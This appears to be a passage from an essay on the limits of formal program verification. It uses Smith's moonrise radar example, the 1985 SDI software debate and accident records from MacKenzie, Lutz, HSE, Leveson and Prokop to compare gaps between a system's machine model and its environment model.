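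A hypothetical radar shows how this sort of mistake can happen even when the program has no fault. The radar sends a pulse every twentieth of a second and times the echo. Radio waves travel about 300,000 km a second, so an echo that takes a fiftieth of a second has covered 6,000 km, and the object is 3,000 km away. The program assumes that every echo belongs to the latest pulse, which is right for anything closer than 7,500 km. When the Moon rises, 384,000 km away, its echo takes 2.56 seconds to return, and the radar sends 51 more pulses in that time. The echo arrives a hundredth of a second after the last of them, so the program places the Moon at 1,500 km, a plausible distance for a missile.

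A proof that the program follows its distance rule would be valid, but the environment model falsely assumes that nothing beyond 7,500 km returns a detectable echo. Smith similarly concluded that the model at Thule was too simple, although the program did not fail in terms of that model. He saw no reason to think that writing a formal specification and proving the program against it would have made anyone think of the Moon.

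Smith mentions two other false alarms. In one, a faulty chip put random digits into the count of Soviet missiles, which is a machine-model gap. In the other, an operator mounted a training tape simulating a full-scale Soviet attack on a spare computer, which then took over when the main one broke down. The spare computer processed its data as designed, but the assumption that data reaching a live system come from real sensors was false. Smith thought hardware was by far the easiest part of a system to get right.

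### What a proof and a simulation both miss

Before writing a program, somebody has to decide which features of the world it will deal with. A program for traffic lights may treat vehicles as lumps of metal that need a certain time to cross a junction. This model leaves out bicycles, which often contain too little iron to trigger the detector under the road. It also leaves out slow vehicles, and Smith once saw the cross traffic get a green light while a tractor was only halfway over. Smith doesn't blame the designers, because a model that included everything would be useless, so every model has to be partial. But the program's actions take place in the real world, which includes the tractor and everything else the model left out.

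In model theory, a branch of logic, a model is a mathematical structure in which every sentence of a formal language is either true or false. For example, the sentence "every echo comes from a missile" is true in a structure that contains only two missiles, both returning echoes. It is false in a structure that contains a missile and the Moon, both returning echoes. Model theory covers which sentences are true in which structures and which sentences follow from others, but not which structure is more like the sky over Greenland.

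Smith drew this as a row of three boxes: the computer with its program, the model, and the world. Program verification, which grew out of model theory, studies the relation between the program and the model. Smith wrote that "we have no theory" of the relation between the model and the world, so he wanted computer scientists to speak of relative consistency instead of "correctness".

He distinguished the moonrise from a simpler kind of mistake. Suppose a specification asks for two numbers, A and B, whose product is C. Given 14, a program with a valid proof may return 1 and 14 when its author wanted 2 and 7. If the author then rules out 1, the program may return −1 and −14. These requirement errors arise in pure arithmetic, where there is no outside world to misdescribe.

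In Smith's view, simulation tests only the relation between program and model. If the designers of the invented radar built a simulator from their own environment model, the simulated sky would have no Moon, and the program could run for a million simulated nights without a false alarm.

Smith's diagram puts the computer and its program in one box, so it doesn't show any difference between the physical computer and the machine model. It therefore shows only one of the two assumptions that a guarantee needs, though Smith discusses hardware faults elsewhere in the paper.

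### A refrigerator's unwritten conditions

Smith uses the example of ordering a refrigerator to show that even a thorough team can omit a requirement, as the designers at Thule did with the Moon. The contract asks for a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, at most 200 watts, a manufacturing cost below $100 and a volume of half a cubic metre. Because of errors in the requirements, a supplier could meet those terms with a chilled plastic bag, or with a machine that fires projectiles whenever someone opens the door.

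But under the contract, good refrigerators would also count as faulty. If a customer ran a toaster inside one, turned it upside down, took it into space or unplugged it, the temperature would leave the permitted range, and we would blame the customer. So the contract also needs a description of the refrigerator's surroundings, including how people will use it.

The natural fix is to add conditions. The refrigerator will stay cold provided that it is plugged in. But there may be a power cut, so the condition should be that current reaches it. The voltage may also drop, the kitchen may heat up to 50 degrees, or someone may fill the shelves with hot soup. Each new condition covers an exception that somebody has thought of. To finish the list, an engineer has to add that nothing else interferes, which no inspection of the kitchen can establish in advance. An ordinary contract can leave cases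 out because the parties share enough common sense to settle them. In a proof, the conclusion doesn't follow without the final condition, so the engineer has to rely on it even though nobody has checked it.

Smith's example doesn't rule out that such a list could be good enough. A limit on an effect can also replace a list of causes. In the tank's environment model, the level rises by at most 2 cm a second, whether the water comes from the pump, rain or melting snow. Engineers can support this limit with measurements of the inlet pipe. But it is still a claim about everything that might happen to the tank, and the new pump made it false.

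Smith also accepted that some surroundings are easier to model than others. Warehouse stocks and flight paths into airports are fairly regular, while negotiations between enemies are not. People also don't ordinarily rely on the model alone. They accept most programs because the programs have worked for a good while in their intended setting, and they expect some failures along the way. A missile defence would, "God willing", never get that experience. At Thule, people had avoided disaster by using a fact about Khrushchev that was not in the radar's model. Smith suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow weapons systems down, so that people would have time to use such knowledge again.

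### Parnas and an enemy who can change the facts

On 28 June 1985, the day the physicians' congress opened, Parnas resigned from a Defense Department panel on computing for missile defence. The panel's nine members were to be paid $1,000 a day, according to the New York Times report *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985). Parnas did not oppose military work and had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains the eight short essays he submitted with his resignation.

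In one essay, Parnas considers whether proofs could make the software reliable. He calls programs mathematical objects and grants that people can prove small ones correct, so he does not need Fetzer's argument that a running program is a physical cause. He objects that nobody could write a specification worth proving anything about.

Software that aims weapons depends on assumptions about the targets. Engineers use these assumptions to decide how the program will recognise a target, how often it will take readings and how it will filter out noise. For example, a program might pick out warheads by their temperature, because a heavy warhead stays warm longer than a balloon. But the Americans could not be certain what Soviet warheads and decoys would look like, and the Soviets could change some of their features on the day of the battle, perhaps by putting heaters in the balloons. At a debate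 at Stanford that December, the physicist Richard Garwin described a subtler trick, which was to make the real warheads look like decoys. A program could then satisfy its specification exactly and still let the warheads through.

The moonrise misled the radar by accident, but an enemy looks for statements in the environment model that it can make false, so the world-model gap is likely to be widest where it does the most harm. The usual remedy is to try the system out, but that was not possible either. Parnas pointed out that even a minor change to an aircraft's software is tested on the ground and then in flight, under conditions close to battle, and that errors still show up in combat. Programmers then fly out to ships by helicopter to correct them. A nuclear war would be over too soon for such corrections. Even if someone did write a formal specification, there would be no way to show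 that a program satisfying it would do what people expected, and Parnas said that he would not know what such a proof meant.

A short program would have to deal with the same unknown decoys as a long one. *"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002), a teaching guide to the dispute, notes that Parnas explicitly called his argument independent of the software's size.

One of Parnas's cases involves both gaps. The software would have to keep working while the enemy destroyed some of the computers, sensors and communication links it relied on. The machine model has to include how much of the equipment works, but that depends on the enemy's actions, which are part of the environment model. Three computers that vote can cope with a worn-out chip in one of them, but the enemy can choose to set off a nuclear explosion where it could disable all three.

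Parnas had seen software cope with failing equipment only when engineers could predict the failures from past experience, the failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. None of these conditions held for missile defence. In twenty years he had come across only one attempt to prove that a program would get the right answer despite a hardware failure, and he thought its assumptions extremely unrealistic.

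### How the project's defenders answered

The panel carried on without Parnas and published its report, the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), in December 1985. The group concluded that the software was feasible, provided that the designers chose the right overall structure. But it conceded that software of this size would inevitably contain errors, and it expected no breakthrough that would let anyone write ten million lines without them. It recommended proofs only for a few critical pieces, such as the code that releases weapons, and thought it even more important to keep those pieces simple. It also agreed that nobody could test the whole defence short of a war.

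The contractors had proposed to coordinate the whole defence tightly. The panel preferred many small groups of satellites, each able to fight without the others. Some satellites would then waste shots on missiles that others had already targeted, but according to the panel's preliminary simulations, the defence would need only about 20 per cent more shots than with perfect coordination. In exchange, the software would be simpler and engineers could test it piece by piece. If each satellite group worked in a test, they could infer that the whole would work. The panel pointed out that military planners already reason this way about nuclear missiles. If 16 out of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners expect a similar proportion to do so in a war, because one missile's failure doesn't usually cause another's.

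The inference depends on the layers failing independently. Suppose a defence has three layers and each lets through a tenth of the warheads that reach it. The Soviet Union had about 9,000 strategic warheads at the time. If the layers fail independently, one warhead in a thousand gets past all three, or about 9. If the same decoys fool every layer, the same tenth may get through each time, and about 900 arrive. Parnas raised this problem at the Stanford debate, according to notes in the Arms-Discussion Digest (1985) by a member of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, who warned that the account might be biased. The panel hoped to avoid shared errors by having different companies write different parts of the software. This would help against programming mistakes, but much less against a mistaken belief about Soviet decoys if all the companies had got it from the same intelligence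 reports.

The panel relied on simulation for whatever engineers could not test, and thought it could "largely (but not completely)" replace testing. It knew about the difficulty Smith had raised. It called for several simulators, which independent teams would check against one another and against the real system, and for "red teams" to invent attacks. It also wanted engineers to replace simulated parts with real ones wherever possible. Putting a real sensor in a simulated battle tests part of the relation between model and world, because the sensor may not behave as its simulated version did, and the panel remarked that new sensors commonly surprise their builders. Smith's claim about simulation is therefore too strong for these mixed tests. However, the attacks would still come from Americans guessing what the Soviet Union might do, and the panel admitted that it was difficult to guess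 this with much confidence.

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence who had also done early work on program proofs, defended the project more bluntly. In a July letter, McCarthy (1985) compared it with AT&T's telephone switching software, which had 50 million lines and 14,000 interconnections, against an estimated 4,500 for the missile defence. The telephone software had worked as soon as AT&T switched it on. A contributor to the Arms-Discussion Digest objected that telephone failures were common but hardly noticeable, because someone whose call is cut off redials without learning that 25,000 other calls were cut off too. In any case, the comparison answers only an objection about size. Unlike the designers of a missile defence, telephone engineers could watch their system in real use every day and faced very few users trying to defeat it.

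McCarthy also wrote that engineers could simulate battles more complex and more stressful than a real attack. But a simulation with ten times as many missiles may still lack the decoy that the enemy uses. McCarthy's unfinished draft *Computing for SDI* (1985) comes closer to addressing this problem. He wrote there that proofs would be especially important because the programs must adapt to uncertainty about the physical environment and the enemy's weapons. He was right that proofs help, since a proof can cover a range of possibilities, as the tank's proof covers every inflow up to 2 cm a second. But somebody has to choose the range, and the enemy's real behaviour has to fall inside it. In *Statement on SDI for RISKS*, written in September 1985, McCarthy gave the opinion that the programs could be written and verified "if the physics of the problem permits" a good defence, a condition that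 leaves the environment for someone else to assess.

At a public debate at Stanford, Richard Lipton, a member of the panel, said that nobody had ever tested the American banking system as a whole, yet it worked reasonably well. Parnas replied with the story of a fraudulent cheque for $38,000 that carried the code of one bank and the name of another. It went back and forth between the two until the money was gone. Lipton said that the banking system had survived. At an earlier debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Danny Cohen, who chaired the panel, brought up the space shuttle, which also needed large and complex software. Parnas answered that NASA can put off a launch until the last second, while a president can't telephone Moscow to put off a war. A missile defence has to work in whatever conditions the enemy picks and can't wait, as NASA can, for weather that fits its environment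 model.

Some of the disagreement was about the requirement. Parnas held the system to Reagan's stated goal and asked whether anyone could trust it to make nuclear missiles obsolete. The panel did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect. It hoped that by the 2000s a defence would be good enough that no Soviet planner could count on a successful attack, and McCarthy also noted that a defence need not be perfect to deter. This weaker aim doesn't require a guarantee. Parnas argued at Stanford that the outcome would still be bad, because the United States would not trust the system and would keep its own missiles, while the Soviet Union would have to plan as if the system worked.

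Bowyer judges that Parnas won the technical argument. In Bowyer's simplified account, Parnas said that nobody could test the system, and Charles Seitz, another panel member, replied that they could build it. This is slightly unfair to the panel's report, which did explain how to test parts of the system and draw conclusions about the whole. But that explanation fails if one wrong belief about the enemy can defeat many parts together, and the panel offered no way to rule that out. Events did not decide the question, because the United States never built the system, as Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*.

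### Ladkin's objections to Smith

Parnas's argument concerns one project, whereas Smith claimed to have found a limit on what anyone can prove about any computer system. Ladkin (1996) replies in *Limiting Program Verification* that Smith's general claim is false.

Ladkin points out that some requirements are purely mathematical. For example, a program may have to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, which for 12 and 18 is 6. This requirement is only about numbers, so an unforeseen event such as a moonrise cannot make it wrong. As long as the chip works as specified, a proof shows that the program does everything its users asked. Smith partly concedes this when he calls the relation between model and world "relatively unproblematic" in mathematics. Hoare's division program also has a purely mathematical requirement. But once an engineer uses the result of such a program to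 point a weapon or close a valve, the requirement is no longer purely mathematical.

Ladkin also disputes Smith's remark that every abstraction does "a certain amount of violence" to its subject. He argues that a description can leave out details and still be true. Someone can correctly call a jacket red without mentioning its pockets, or count five oranges in a bowl without noting their colour or taste. He contrasts such descriptions with a one-tenth scale model of an aeroplane, which has its own length that differs from the real one. He calls that kind of model a facsimile, and he thinks Smith treats every description as one.

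This is right, and it helps to locate what went wrong at Thule. "Every missile above the horizon returns an echo" could be true even though it leaves out the Moon. "Every echo comes from a missile" is false because the Moon returns echoes too. A warning program needs the second statement because it has to infer missiles from echoes. Safety proofs often need statements like this, for instance that nothing else makes the water rise. An omission is therefore harmless in a statement about the things somebody did consider, but dangerous in a statement that there is nothing else to consider, such as the refrigerator's final condition that nothing else interferes.

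Ladkin observes that the absence in 1985 of a theory of how models relate to the world doesn't show that there can't be one. To support this, he adapts George Berkeley's objection to John Locke, who on a common reading held that we perceive only our ideas of things and never the things themselves. Berkeley asked how anyone could then know that an idea resembled its object. Similarly, Ladkin argues, if we knew the world only through models, we could never tell whether a model fitted it. But we can tell that the scale model resembles an aeroplane and not a turnip, so we must have some other access to the world, and may sometimes be able to describe it directly in a specification.

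The argument counts against the view that models cut us off from the world completely, which Smith did not hold. He wrote that people often discover how good a model is when they act on it, provided they can recover from small mistakes. He and Ladkin can therefore agree that comparing a model with the world takes observation. The tank's engineers can measure the inflow for a year before they rely on their limit, but nobody could observe a Soviet attack before relying on missile defence software.

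Smith doubted that anyone could formally specify much about human behaviour. Ladkin replies that parts of the crew manual for the Airbus A320 already have a formal specification, and that a proof can take the form "if the operators do their part, the system does such and such". That proof is as rigorous as any other, though Ladkin acknowledges that whether the operators will do their part is a separate matter. The condition about the operators has the same role as the statements about the valve and the inflow in the tank's environment model.

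Smith had asked whether we could sleep more easily if someone proved all the missile systems correct, and answered no. Ladkin answers that he certainly would. But by "correct" Ladkin means that the system does what people need it to do, which would help anyone sleep better, while Smith means that a program agrees with its specification, because that is all that verification delivers. They disagree little about actual systems. Ladkin accepts that proving a program correct doesn't in general guarantee that it does what we intend, and calls the requirements the logical weak point. He says that for some systems, including missile warning and drug dispensing, it may remain uncertain whether the system does what users want. He also allows that a proof of correctness may well be impossible for some systems that really depend on facsimiles.

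These objections refute Smith's universal limit, but not the narrower claim that a proof provides no evidence for its own environment model. A purely mathematical program needs no such evidence, and the tank's engineers can collect it with a measuring stick and enough time. For missile defence, neither Smith's critics nor the Eastport group explained how anyone could collect enough.

### Which limits of 1985 remain

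The 1985 limit on size no longer holds. Smith put the state of the art at several hundred lines, and every program whose proof Parnas had seen was well under 500. The 2009 proof of the seL4 kernel covered 8,700 lines of C. That is less than a thousandth of ten million lines, but researchers have continued since then, and in 1996 Ladkin saw no inherent reason why proofs could not cover very large systems. Parnas also worried that nobody except the author would read a long proof, so errors in it would go unnoticed, but proof-checking software now checks every step.

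Smith's remark that computer programs have no common sense is also out of date. A current language model will name the noise, the weight and the hot soup when asked what a refrigerator contract leaves out, and will mention the Moon when asked what might reflect a radar signal. Designers can now compile, in minutes, much longer lists of background assumptions than they could in 1985. They still have to find out whether each assumption is true, and even a long list may be incomplete.

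Engineers can also prove more about systems that keep running when some of their computers fail. Such a proof assumes a limit on how many computers fail, or on how they fail. In a data centre, records of past failures can justify the limit. In the war Parnas had in mind, the enemy would try to exceed the limit and would also choose the decoys. Better proof tools would not have helped the designers predict those choices.

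## Comparing the two gaps: Barwise's verdict and the record of failures

Fetzer's critics argued about computers that might not behave as described, while the critics of missile defence argued about surroundings that nobody could observe in advance. In 1989 the logician Jon Barwise considered both problems and judged the surroundings much harder to model than the computers. He gave an argument but no measurements, and records of accidents and software faults provide a rough test of his view.

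### Barwise's two kinds of correctness

Barwise called a program correct if it carries out the intended algorithm when it runs on a given machine, and a computer system correct if the machine carries out the intended task in the real world. In the water tank example, program correctness means sending the close command after a reading of 90, and system correctness means keeping the water below the rim. Proving system correctness requires reliable models of both the computer and its surroundings, including the users. People who verify programs usually take the algorithm as given, and Barwise complained that this "begs at least half the question" of whether the system works.

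Barwise blamed what he called the Fallacy of Identification, treating a mathematical model as if it were the thing it describes. Mathematicians do this harmlessly while they work on a proof, but they have to stop when the proof is finished. He thought builders of computer systems often forget to stop, because their model of the surroundings is hidden in the design of the algorithm. The tank's program contains the number 90 but nothing about the inflow. Someone chose 90 on the assumption that the water would rise by at most 2 cm a second, and a programmer who reads only the program has no reason to check that assumption.

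Barwise gave several reasons why a computer is easier to model than its surroundings. People build computers and understand how they work, so they can explain why a model of a computer fits it. For most other things, the only evidence for a model is that its predictions have come true so far. The surroundings also usually include people. A good model of a user may have to cover the user's goals, beliefs about the program, and physical abilities, such as how quickly and accurately they can move a mouse. Beliefs are especially hard to model because they depend on how the program has behaved in the past. For example, an attendant may prop the valve open if the program's behavior has led them to think the tank's sensor reads too high.

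Like Smith, Barwise expected people to improve their models by acting on them, but he warned that after a mismatch in a critical system "we may not be around" to revise them. He called modelling the computer or the solar system "a piece of cake" compared with modelling users and their surroundings.

Barwise supported this by remarking that many supposed bugs in widely used programs are really situations or uses that nobody anticipated. He referred readers to Smith's paper for documented cases but didn't count them. A proof also needs only true statements about the parts of the surroundings it relies on, not a complete model. We therefore can't infer from the difficulty of modeling the surroundings in full how often the statements in a particular environment model are false, or how much harm results when they are.

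### Ladkin's device and its twin

Peter Ladkin, whose objections to Smith came up in connection with missile warning, saw a different, logical asymmetry. Suppose a system satisfies its specification S whenever its hardware works. Ladkin replaces S with a weaker specification, which says that either the hardware has failed or S holds. The system satisfies this specification even when a chip breaks. Ladkin insists that this is more than a trick, because it tells the owner whom to call. If the system satisfies the weaker specification but not S, the hardware must have failed, so the owner needs an engineer to replace the circuit board, and the programmers would find nothing to fix. Ladkin then claims that no similar technique protects a system against failures in its requirements.

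But the same device does work for the environment model. "Either A is false or B is true" means the same as "if A is true, then B is true". The tank's second condition was that W and S together entail R, so whenever S holds, either W is false or R is true. In other words, if the computer did everything in S, then either the tank did not start empty, the water rose by more than 2 cm in some second, a reading was wrong by more than 1 cm, the valve closed late or leaked, or the level never exceeded 100 cm. The stronger pump cannot make that statement false either. And if the tank overflows although the computer did everything in S, the owner knows to inspect the pump, the sensor and the valve. Ladkin's own conditional about human operators has the same form.

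His claim does hold for requirement errors. A matching sentence for the village would say that either R failed to capture what the villagers wanted or the villagers got what they wanted. Nobody can prove this from the program, because the second half has no formal version. Any attempt to write one would produce another requirement, which might also be wrong. So the two gaps are logically alike, and logic does not cover requirement errors.

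Neither device makes harm less likely. The weaker statement remains true in both of the tank's overflows. The rewording only changes the name of the failure, from a broken specification to a broken assumption.

### A bound on the chance of harm

If we combine these either-or statements and allow for a mistaken proof or requirement, we get a list of every way a system with a proof can still do harm: the proof, the machine model, the environment model, or the requirement is wrong. From that list we can derive a limit on the probability of harm, Pr(harm). We write Pr(harm | fault) for the probability of harm given that a particular fault is present.

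1. Harm happens only if at least one of the four faults is present.
2. The probability that a particular fault is present and harm happens is Pr(fault) × Pr(harm | fault).
3. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities.

Therefore:

Pr(harm) ≤ Pr(proof wrong) × Pr(harm | proof wrong)
+ Pr(machine model wrong) × Pr(harm | machine model wrong)
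+ Pr(environment model wrong) × Pr(harm | environment model wrong)
+ Pr(requirement wrong) × Pr(harm | requirement wrong)

The sum is an upper limit because it counts some cases twice, such as an overflow that needs both a missed control cycle and a stronger pump. The limit holds whether or not the faults are independent.

In an invented example covering one year at the tank, the proof is wrong with probability 10⁻⁶, the machine model with probability 10⁻⁴ and the environment model with probability 10⁻². In this example, the requirement is right and every fault does harm.

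| Change | Limit on the probability of harm | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010101 | |
| Machine ten times better | 0.010011 | 0.9% |
| Perfect machine | 0.010001 | 1.0% |
| Environment model ten times better | 0.001101 | 89% |

With these figures, money spent on improving the computer is almost wasted, because even a computer that never failed would lower the limit by only one per cent. If the environment model became a hundred times better, its term would equal the computer's, and improving either one would then help equally.

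The ranking also depends on the assumption that every fault does harm. Suppose the inflow exceeds its limit one year in a hundred, but the tank's safety margin can absorb up to 4.5 cm a second, so only one in a thousand of those years ends in an overflow. The environment term falls to 10⁻⁵. If half of all machine faults cause an overflow, the machine term is 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times as large. A generous margin against errors in the environment model can therefore reverse the ranking, even though that model is wrong a hundred times as often as the machine model.

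So Barwise's verdict about which model is harder to get right doesn't settle which gap does more damage. We need the products in the formula to settle that. Accident records are a natural place to look for them, because an accident enters the record only if a fault occurred and did harm.

### Deaths that involved computers

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist of technology, tried to count every accidental death worldwide in which a computer played a part, up to the end of 1992. He explains in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that his main source was *Software Engineering Notes*, a newsletter in which the computer scientist Peter Neumann had published reports of computer failures since 1976. MacKenzie read every issue, looked for an official inquiry or independent investigation into each fatal case, and sorted the cases by their main computer-related cause.

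| Main cause | Deaths | Deaths without the three largest accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Physical failure or disturbance of the computer | 48 | 48 |
| Software error | 30 | 30 |
| Problems between people and computers | 988, plus "tens" | 172, plus "tens" |
| Too little information | 9 | 9 |

The "tens" are cancer patients at a hospital in North Staffordshire, where doctors could not say exactly how many had died because of faulty treatment. MacKenzie gave the total as 1,100, plus or minus 1,000. A stricter definition of "computer-related" would remove most of the cases. But the newsletter relied on the English-language press and missed many industrial accidents, so full reporting might double the number.

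The physical causes correspond most closely to the machine-model gap, but the evidence for them is poor. Nearly all involve electromagnetic interference. In one case, an anti-theft device accidentally reprogrammed a pacemaker. Twenty of the 48 deaths were on the warship HMS *Sheffield*, which failed to detect an incoming missile in 1982 because its own satellite transmission interfered with its warning equipment. If that equipment counts as a sensor, as the tank's level gauge did, this was a world-model gap. Another 22 deaths were in American military helicopters, whose makers denied that interference was to blame. MacKenzie rated the evidence good for only one of the 48 deaths, that of a worker whose boring machine restarted because of a faulty capacitor.

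Only two cases are classed as software errors. One is the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose program could switch from X-ray mode to electron mode while leaving the beam at X-ray strength, about a hundred times too strong. Two patients died of overdoses. The error was in the program, so a proof against a suitable specification would have revealed it.

The other case is harder to classify. A Patriot air defence battery tracks a missile by predicting where it will be next, which requires accurate times. The Patriot's computer counted tenths of a second and multiplied by a 24-bit version of one tenth to get seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, so the result was about 0.0001% too small. An upgrade added a more accurate conversion, but the programmers left it out in one place, so the program compared times converted in two different ways. The discrepancy grew as long as the computer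 ran. After 100 hours it was about a third of a second, in which a Scud missile travels more than half a kilometre. In February 1991, a battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours when a Scud arrived. The battery did not fire, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers.

A proof that used the computer's real arithmetic would have exposed the missing conversion. But the army already knew about the problem. It had warned crews about "very long run times" but hadn't treated the problem as urgent because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery for so long, which was a false belief about the surroundings. Restarting the computer takes about a minute and would have reset the clock. The corrected software arrived the day after the attack.

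In most of the accidents caused by problems in how people and computers interacted, MacKenzie found no sign that the computer had malfunctioned. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer correctly tracked the aircraft as climbing, but the crew, who were fighting off small boats, believed it was descending towards them. Their large display could not show changes of altitude as they happened. Near Strasbourg in 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees and instead set the aircraft to descend at 3,300 feet a minute. The panel showed either setting as a two-digit number. The aircraft flew into a mountain, and 87 people died. At the North Staffordshire hospital, staff kept making a correction by hand after new software had begun to make it automatically. The double correction gave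 about a thousand patients too little radiation, and nobody noticed for nine years.

In each of these cases, a proof about the computer could have been valid, but the designers had a wrong picture of the people, or none at all. These world-model gaps account for about 20 times as many deaths as physical causes do, or between three and four times as many without the three largest accidents. The second ratio is probably a better guide to what usually happens, because the first depends on a few airliners. On that basis, a perfect machine would have prevented about a fifth of the deaths in these two categories, compared with one per cent in the invented example. The true share may be larger, as MacKenzie suspected that interference and software errors often escape notice because, unlike a broken part, they leave nothing in the wreckage. It may also be smaller, because most of the cases that MacKenzie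 listed under interference are doubtful.

### Spacecraft, factories and rockets

Deaths are rare and varied, so researchers have also counted faults. In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Robyn Lutz (1993) of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory examined 87 safety-related software errors from the Voyager spacecraft and 122 from Galileo. Engineers had found all of them during late testing. Lutz traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the flaw in the project that had made the mistake likely.

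In about half of the faults (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo), the program did not do what its requirements called for. Usually the programmers had misunderstood the requirements, rather than made the ordinary programming mistakes that a proof could catch. Nearly half of the safety-related errors of this kind involved a requirement that nobody had written down. Other faults arose where the software met the rest of the spacecraft, overwhelmingly because teams had failed to tell each other something, such as how a piece of equipment behaved. That equipment is part of the software's surroundings, so these faults were gaps between model and world, which testing caught in time.

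The study covers only software errors, so it can't show how often the computers themselves went wrong, but it does show that engineers were still learning about the surroundings very late. In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski (2004) reported that engineers working on spacecraft and similar systems continue to learn after launch.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, analysed 34 incidents with industrial control systems. The analysis dates from 1995, and HSE's *Out of control* (2003) repeats it unchanged. The primary causes, which FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives as percentages, come to these numbers of incidents:

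| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after the system went into use | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

About one incident in seven arose in design and implementation, the stage at which programmers might make the errors that a proof would find. More arose from later changes, which would include the tank's new pump but also a new version of its program. HSE sorted the incidents by when the mistake occurred, so its categories don't show whether the machine or the surroundings had departed from a model. For example, a computer failure could count as a specification problem if it happened because nobody had asked for a backup.

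Nancy Leveson (2020), in *Communications of the ACM*, puts the share much higher than HSE's 44%. Drawing on nearly 40 years in system safety and hundreds of accident reports, she writes that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, and that none she has seen came from a faulty implementation of "correct, complete, and safe requirements". She concludes that formal verification would not have prevented any of them. In her account, controllers most often behave unsafely because their model of the process they control is wrong. For example, a pilot or program may fail to respond to a stall because that model wrongly represents the aircraft as not stalling.

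Leveson has studied more accidents than almost anyone, but the word "complete" makes her claim hard to test. After any accident, an investigator can think of a requirement that would have prevented it and call the original requirements incomplete. MacKenzie listed the Therac-25 deaths under software error. Leveson, who had published a detailed investigation of the machine with Clark Turner, could reply that adequate requirements would have included a check on the strength of the beam, and both descriptions would be true. Her claim is better evidence about where engineers should look for improvements than about how often programs fail to match their specifications.

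*Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, a newer study by Prokop, analyses 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023 in which software behaved unexpectedly and caused or nearly caused a loss. Two NASA teams spent two years collecting the incidents, nine-tenths of which occurred in spaceflight or aviation. In 40% of them, the program lacked code for a situation that arose. Unexpected sensor input caused 15%. Only ten of the 55 were programming errors in the traditional sense, such as a mistyped symbol or two tasks that interfered with each other. Prokop attributed none of the incidents to a compiler, an operating system or a programming language.

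Those are the layers between a program's text and the processor, so their absence from the list suggests that the software part of the machine model is very reliable in aerospace. Prokop also found that restarting the computer would have fixed the problem in only four cases. A restart clears a temporary fault such as a flipped bit, but it doesn't change a program built on wrong assumptions about its surroundings. However, Prokop was collecting cases of misbehaving software and would have left out computers that broke down, so the list is weak evidence about processors and memory chips.

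One of the most recent incidents on Prokop's list is the 2023 loss of Hakuto-R, a Japanese lunar lander. As the lander passed over the rim of a crater, the ground beneath it dropped by about 3 km, and its altimeter correctly reported a sudden jump in height. The software treated such a jump as an altimeter fault and ignored the readings from then on. The lander descended to what it calculated was the surface, but it was still about 5 km too high, and it hovered there until its fuel ran out. The computer had correctly followed a program that relied on a false assumption about the Moon.

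Security is an exception to this pattern. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) agrees that only a tiny proportion of software failures come from bugs (departures from the specification), and that mistakes about requirements are by far the most common cause. But it adds that the overwhelming majority of reported security vulnerabilities are implementation errors. An ordinary user may never type the one input in a billion that makes a program overrun its memory, but an attacker searches for it. Proofs are therefore worth more against attackers than one would infer from the accident figures. The council also warned that evidence about software failures in general was very poor, and much of it anecdotal.

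### One accident, several labels

In nearly all of these studies, mistakes about requirements and surroundings outnumber programming errors. The names for these mistakes vary between studies, and the same event can appear under different headings.

In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up less than a minute after lift-off. Its navigation software, taken from the older Ariane 4, converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 4 never flew fast enough horizontally at that stage of its flight to exceed this limit, but Ariane 5 did. Prokop lists the loss as a traditional programming error. Leveson uses it to show that the same software can be safe in one rocket and unsafe in another. In the terms used for the tank, it was a world-model gap, because a statement about the flight path that was true of Ariane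 4 was false of Ariane 5.

It also counts against Leveson's view that formal verification would not have helped. A proof that the conversion never overflows would have needed the statement about the flight path as a written premise. The proof would not have shown that the premise was false, but an engineer could have checked it against the new rocket's planned trajectory, which was known.

Another of Prokop's cases concerns F-22 fighters, whose navigation and communication systems crashed in 2007 when the aircraft crossed the International Date Line. A programmer might call this a bug in the handling of longitude. A requirements engineer might call it a missing requirement, though Prokop asks whether anyone should have had to write one about the date line. The fault could also lie in an environment model in which longitude never jumps from 180 degrees west to 180 degrees east. "Missing requirement"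 can mean that nobody had said what people wanted, as with the village that ran out of water. More often in these records, it means that people's wishes were known, such as for the aircraft to keep flying, but a fact about the world was missing. Only the first kind is a requirement error, but none of these studies counts the two separately.

How we classify some cases also depends on where we draw the computer's boundary, as it did with the tank's sensor. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus dived suddenly after one of its units sent data with false spikes in the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. Prokop records this as unexpected sensor input, but the unit was itself a computer, and the spikes began inside it. The dive came from a world-model gap if we draw the boundary around the flight control computer, but from a machine-model gap if we draw it around all the aircraft's electronics. Reclassifying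 a few such cases would not overturn a ratio of 20 to 1, but it could matter to a ratio of 3 or 4 to 1.

### Bugs in verified software

Almost all the systems in these records ran programs that nobody had proved correct. A guarantee for a verified system depends on what still goes wrong after a proof has removed the ordinary programming errors, and a few researchers have studied those remaining failures directly.

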